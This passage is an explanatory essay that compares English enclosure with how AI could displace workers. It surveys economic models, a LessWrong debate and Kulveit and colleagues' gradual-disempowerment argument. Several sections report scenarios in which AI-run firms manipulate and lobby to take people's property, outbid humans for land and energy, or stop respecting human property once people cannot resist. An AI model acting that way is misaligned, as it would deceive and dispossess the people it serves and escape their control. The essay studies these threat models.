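| Edhan and Hellman | Not included | Grows through investment | Workers, capital owners and AI owners have separate incomes | Total pay can shrink while pay per remaining job rises |

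### Who receives the rent?

Even in the models where wages fare worst, people don't necessarily become poor. In Korinek and Suh's model, the typical household is not ruined when wages collapse, because it also owns the capital and the fixed resource.

Restrepo makes a similar point about land. He argues that even if land is scarce and AI does not expand its supply, wages and land rents together would still be higher than before AI. He concludes that AI cannot make "us" collectively worse off, because we own these other resources just as we own our labour.

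This is true of people as a group, but many individuals own no land. In the plot example, the landlord and tenant's combined income rises from at most 10 food a day before the firm's offer to 81 afterwards, but the tenant earns only 1 of that and cannot afford to eat. In the example based on Barnett's model, a family living on wages alone loses half its income, while a family that had been getting a tenth of its income from land would be about fifty times richer.

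Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through a universal payment, or treating compute as a public resource. Either would give people an income that does not depend on the value of their labour. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then receive even less than their work adds to output, and would depend on transfers from a government that those owners could influence.

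## How far does English enclosure resemble the position of people next to AI?

The landowners who gained from enclosure also controlled the Parliament that authorised it, so people who worry about the power of AI's owners sometimes cite enclosure as a precedent. One such argument took place in the comments on Bensinger, Howe and colleagues' *The Problem*, posted on 5 August 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The post came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligent AI because it expects such AI to cause human extinction.

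### The argument on LessWrong

One commenter doubted the post, arguing that competition between many AI firms would make them serve people, much as it makes a baker sell good bread. Another replied that firms run by AIs much smarter than people could use small print, manipulative advertising and lobbying to take everything people own without breaking any law. This commenter cited enclosure as a precedent, saying the English elite had used it to deliberately impoverish most of the country while the economy did fine.

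An optimist answered that England later led the Industrial Revolution, which brought the first large and lasting rise in living standards for every class. The optimist accepted that enclosure hurt many people, especially during Engels' pause, the decades when wages lagged behind output. The pessimist replied that the later gains went to other people, and that the pessimist's claim had only been "we won't be fine". The optimist thought such reforms usually create many more winners than losers, but the pessimist said the winners from AI might be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans.

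The pessimist exaggerates what enclosure did. Landowners mostly wanted higher rents, and few set out to make anyone poor. Much of the country had lost its commons before 1750, and after that most farm labourers probably had no grazing to lose. But many smallholders and cottagers did lose land or a cow while the economy grew, and most of them died before wages caught up.

The optimist is right about the long run but gives enclosure too much credit for it. The gain in farm productivity was probably modest, so it can explain only a small part of the later rise in real wages. A gain in total output also doesn't mean that winners outnumber losers, as the earlier example shows, where output rises and all 100 workers lose.

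Nobody has counted the winners and losers from enclosure, and the result would depend on who was included. There would probably be far more winners than losers among everyone who later ate bread from enclosed fields, but there might well be more losers among the commoners of one parish in the year of its enclosure award. The two commenters disagree partly because they have different people in mind.

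Some writers also use "enclosure" to describe AI companies' use of public writing as training data. Examples include *AI automation is enclosure* and an argument by the economist Maximilian Kasy, reported by interest.co.nz. This is a different claim, about who should be paid for the writing.

### Losing out lawfully

Third Bit's blog post *Big Tech is Like the Enclosure Movement* (2026) stresses that enclosure was not neutral arbitration, because the landowners who stood to benefit came from the class that controlled Parliament. They still needed an Act of Parliament to end common rights. A company needs no such Act to replace its staff with AI, because employees have no right to keep selling their labour at the old price.

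In law, a wage is more like customary use than a common right. People plan their lives around it, but the law does not treat it as their property. People who lose their jobs may get notice and some severance pay, but nothing for the years of earnings they expected.

| In an enclosed parish | What they received | Closest case today | What they would receive if AI firms took over the land or the work |
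|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of strips or a common-right cottage | A plot of land | Owner of a house, land or shares | The sale price, rent or dividends |
| Tenant of a common-right cottage | Nothing, because the landlord got the plot | Tenant of a house or farm | Nothing once the lease ends, because the landlord gets the higher rent |
| Customary user | Nothing | Employee with no property | Little or nothing beyond notice and severance pay |

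The table leaves out public support, which many employees could claim today, and what people gain as customers. A tenant with no shares might still get cheap medical advice from an AI, while Parliament's commissioners had nothing similar to offer a cottager.

Compensation should be easier to afford with AI than it was with enclosure. The extra rent from enclosure could have covered commoners' losses only where enclosing the land was cheap. In the example based on Restrepo's model, workers end up with 1 percent of all income, so doubling their pay would cost everyone else about 1 percent of theirs.

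Those who gain also need a reason to pay. In Robinson's account of enclosure, landowners no longer had to make a credible offer once Parliament could overrule objectors. Workers can still put pressure on employers by striking, so they may have more bargaining power now than later. But a promise to pay them in twenty years is worth little if nobody can enforce it by then.

Those who stand to gain from AI also influence the rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation to protect their profits. But these companies have much less power over the rules than the self-interested House of Commons committees had over enclosure, because they have to persuade legislators who also answer to voters.

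### Employers who still needed workers

After labourers lost the commons, employers still needed their work. Farmers needed them at harvest, and mine and factory owners needed their children. This demand for labour is largely why wages could eventually recover.

Another commenter on *The Problem* argues that capitalism has been good for people because owners could not replace them with something faster, better and cheaper. The commenter says it has been much worse for animals, because owners mostly do not value their labour or welfare, and expects AIs to treat humans similarly, since they would have many uses for our land but would not need our labour.

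The economist Wassily Leontief made a related comparison between workers and horses in 1966. Railways took over long-distance transport in nineteenth-century England, yet the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Motor vehicles and tractors then arrived, and they could do almost everything a horse did. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak. Hay had become much cheaper, but not cheap enough to make most horses worth keeping.

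Leontief feared that workers would be displaced as horses had been, but over the following half-century they were not. The example of horses shows that workers who have kept their jobs through many new machines can still lose them to the next one. It is a poor guide to what would happen to people afterwards, because people, unlike horses, can own shares and vote.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from wages to society as a whole. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. They argue that the economy produces what people want mostly because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and producers have much less reason to serve people.

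If full automation leaves no important work that only people can do, the recovery of English wages after 1840 is little guide to what would follow. If some such work remains, the recovery is a more useful precedent, but workers might first have to live through a period of stagnant wages, as they did in England before 1840.

### What people fall back on now

Few people in rich countries could live off land today, so the autarky guarantee is worth very little to them. Most working households already depend on wages, which makes them closer to Shaw-Taylor's labourers than to a cottager with a cow. They would fall back on savings, public support and trade with other people.

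Savings differ from a cow because most people have to use them up. A household that spends 2,000 a month and has 20,000 saved can last ten months. To live on a 4 percent return without touching the savings, it would need 600,000.

Rapid growth could make even small investments valuable, but only to people who have them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that AI could freeze people's shares of wealth. If AI does all the work, including starting businesses, nobody can get ahead by working. If everyone also has equally good AI advice, everyone earns the same return. If investments then grow fiftyfold, 10,000 becomes 500,000 and a million becomes 50 million, but someone with nothing still has nothing and can no longer earn the money for a first investment.

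People whom AI firms will not hire could also work for one another. A teacher could teach a plumber's children in return for repairs, whatever AI firms would charge for either service. But both would still need food, energy and housing, which they cannot produce by teaching and plumbing. Unless someone in the group owns land, its members must sell something to outsiders, who could buy from AI firms instead.

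### Being outbid for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, but their share of the economy shrinks and they have less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

One way people could become absolutely disempowered is if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 30 on rent, 10 on energy and 60 on everything else. If AI makes everything else free but rent and energy triple in price, the household will need 120 for rent and energy, which is more than its income.

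Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that if human customers make up a tiny part of the market, firms may no longer find it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains people rely on. While people still have money, this seems less likely than higher prices, since a small market can still be profitable. It becomes more plausible if the same land and energy would earn much more from AI firms.

Enclosure took land from the poor mainly by ending their rights to it, whereas in the AI case the land would go to the highest bidder. The result could be much the same for a tenant. An owner-occupier is safer, but higher energy prices and property taxes could still hurt them. Noah Smith favours limits on how much land and energy data centres may use, and these would protect tenants as well as owners.

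*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from work until they cannot afford basic needs. No single AI system or event causes this, so the paper concludes that much of the response has to come later in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. That response depends heavily on public support.

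### Losing public support

Parliament could cut poor relief in 1834 without the consent of the people who relied on it. Today's welfare systems are far more generous, and many of the people who use them can vote.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about why states support their citizens. They argue that governments have invested in people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. Their example of a state without that need is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its government can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal without having to bargain with taxpayers.

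If AI firms paid most taxes, every country could become a little like this. Paying people an income out of those taxes would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but it would also make citizens depend on the state for their income when it no longer relied on their taxes.

However, dependence on citizens' work cannot fully explain public support. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and politicians are often afraid to cut them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that established voting rights can protect people the state does not need economically. But pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's government still relies on Norwegian workers, so neither case fully tests this idea.

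### Losing the power to defend it

Wider voting rights are probably the most encouraging difference from enclosure. Hardly any labourers could vote against the MPs who passed enclosure Acts, whereas most adults in democracies can now vote for higher taxes on AI, limits on its use of land, or a guaranteed income.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but think they could matter less. Politicians could come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the existing law is. AI firms could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and so win rules that make them wealthier. Governments that feared falling behind other countries would have a reason to hand more decisions to AI.

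They also point out that every government has so far needed people to enforce its orders, and that those people can refuse. The militia in 1607 and the special constables at Otmoor were both reluctant to act against people destroying hedges and fences, but automated police would have no sympathy for such people.

But reluctance did not save the commons in either place. It delayed enclosure and made it harder, so automating the police would remove a real protection, though a weaker one than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

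Their account has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines their scenario alongside a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because a slower or interrupted transition would give voters time to notice what they were losing and act. English commoners had decades of warning, since enclosure went parish by parish, but they had no votes.

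### Would owners keep their property?

So far, anyone with enough land or shares has looked fairly safe. Guive Assadi thinks such owners could stay safe even if people did no work and lived entirely off capital. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes letting AIs own property, which would give them a reason to uphold the rules that also protect people's property. The interview introduces him as chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

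In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the other states hold back mainly because seizing everything would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy, as he says happened when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921.

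Enclosure is a difficult case for this argument because Parliament ended common rights over about a fifth of England and no such collapse followed. Parliament could do this because it gave land to people with a recognised title and treated everyone else as having lost nothing they owned, so other landowners had no reason to think they would be next.

Assadi's argument therefore works best for the kinds of property that the powerful also own. If AIs held shares and land, they might well hesitate to abolish everyone's shares and land, but they would have less reason to protect a tenancy or a pension. Even an owner's title could lose its value, without anyone breaking the rules, if a new land tax were set higher than any human could pay.

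The commenter who compared people with animals is even more pessimistic, and expects property rights to last only until humans can no longer resist having their property taken. Whether that happens depends on what AIs turn out to want. The history of enclosure can't settle that question, because English landowners and labourers were all human and often belonged to the same church.

### Sharing the ownership

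If owners are safer than workers, one way to protect people is to make everyone an owner. Governments could give each citizen shares in AI companies, or hold the shares in a public fund and pay out the dividends. Unlike wages, dividends would not fall if human labour lost its value. Treating compute as a public resource, as Restrepo suggests, would have a similar effect.

At enclosure, many small owners received land in exchange for their common rights and soon sold it, some because they could not afford the fences. If people were given shares in AI, those who had just lost their wages might sell them just as quickly, and to the same sort of buyer. A fund that nobody could sell would avoid this. It would also provide for people not yet born, as the Board of Agriculture's draft bill of 1796 tried to do by permanently setting aside waste land for labourers.

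A government that controls a public fund's dividends can cut them. Individual shares are harder for a government to take away, but their owners can lose them more easily, so a country might reasonably want both.

The LessWrong essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that even widespread ownership would not be enough. A comment on it compares people today with eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept their power for longer if they had united to hold back industry. They did not, because their individual interests often lay elsewhere. Shareholders could likewise vote, one profitable decision at a time, to hand control of their companies to AI. They would still receive dividends, but might have little say over anything else.

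This is relative disempowerment, and people disagree about how bad it would be. The same commenter finds a peaceful version much less troubling if AIs deserve a share in the future, as our children do. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls. A labourer worried about next month's rent might reasonably care more about the dividend than about relative power.

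Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They propose limiting how much influence AI accumulates and strengthening people's control over institutions. They also want better measurement, including of AI's share of national output, the proportion of big corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Tracking rent and energy costs as a share of ordinary incomes would also be useful, because it could show people losing their fallback while wages and output were still rising.
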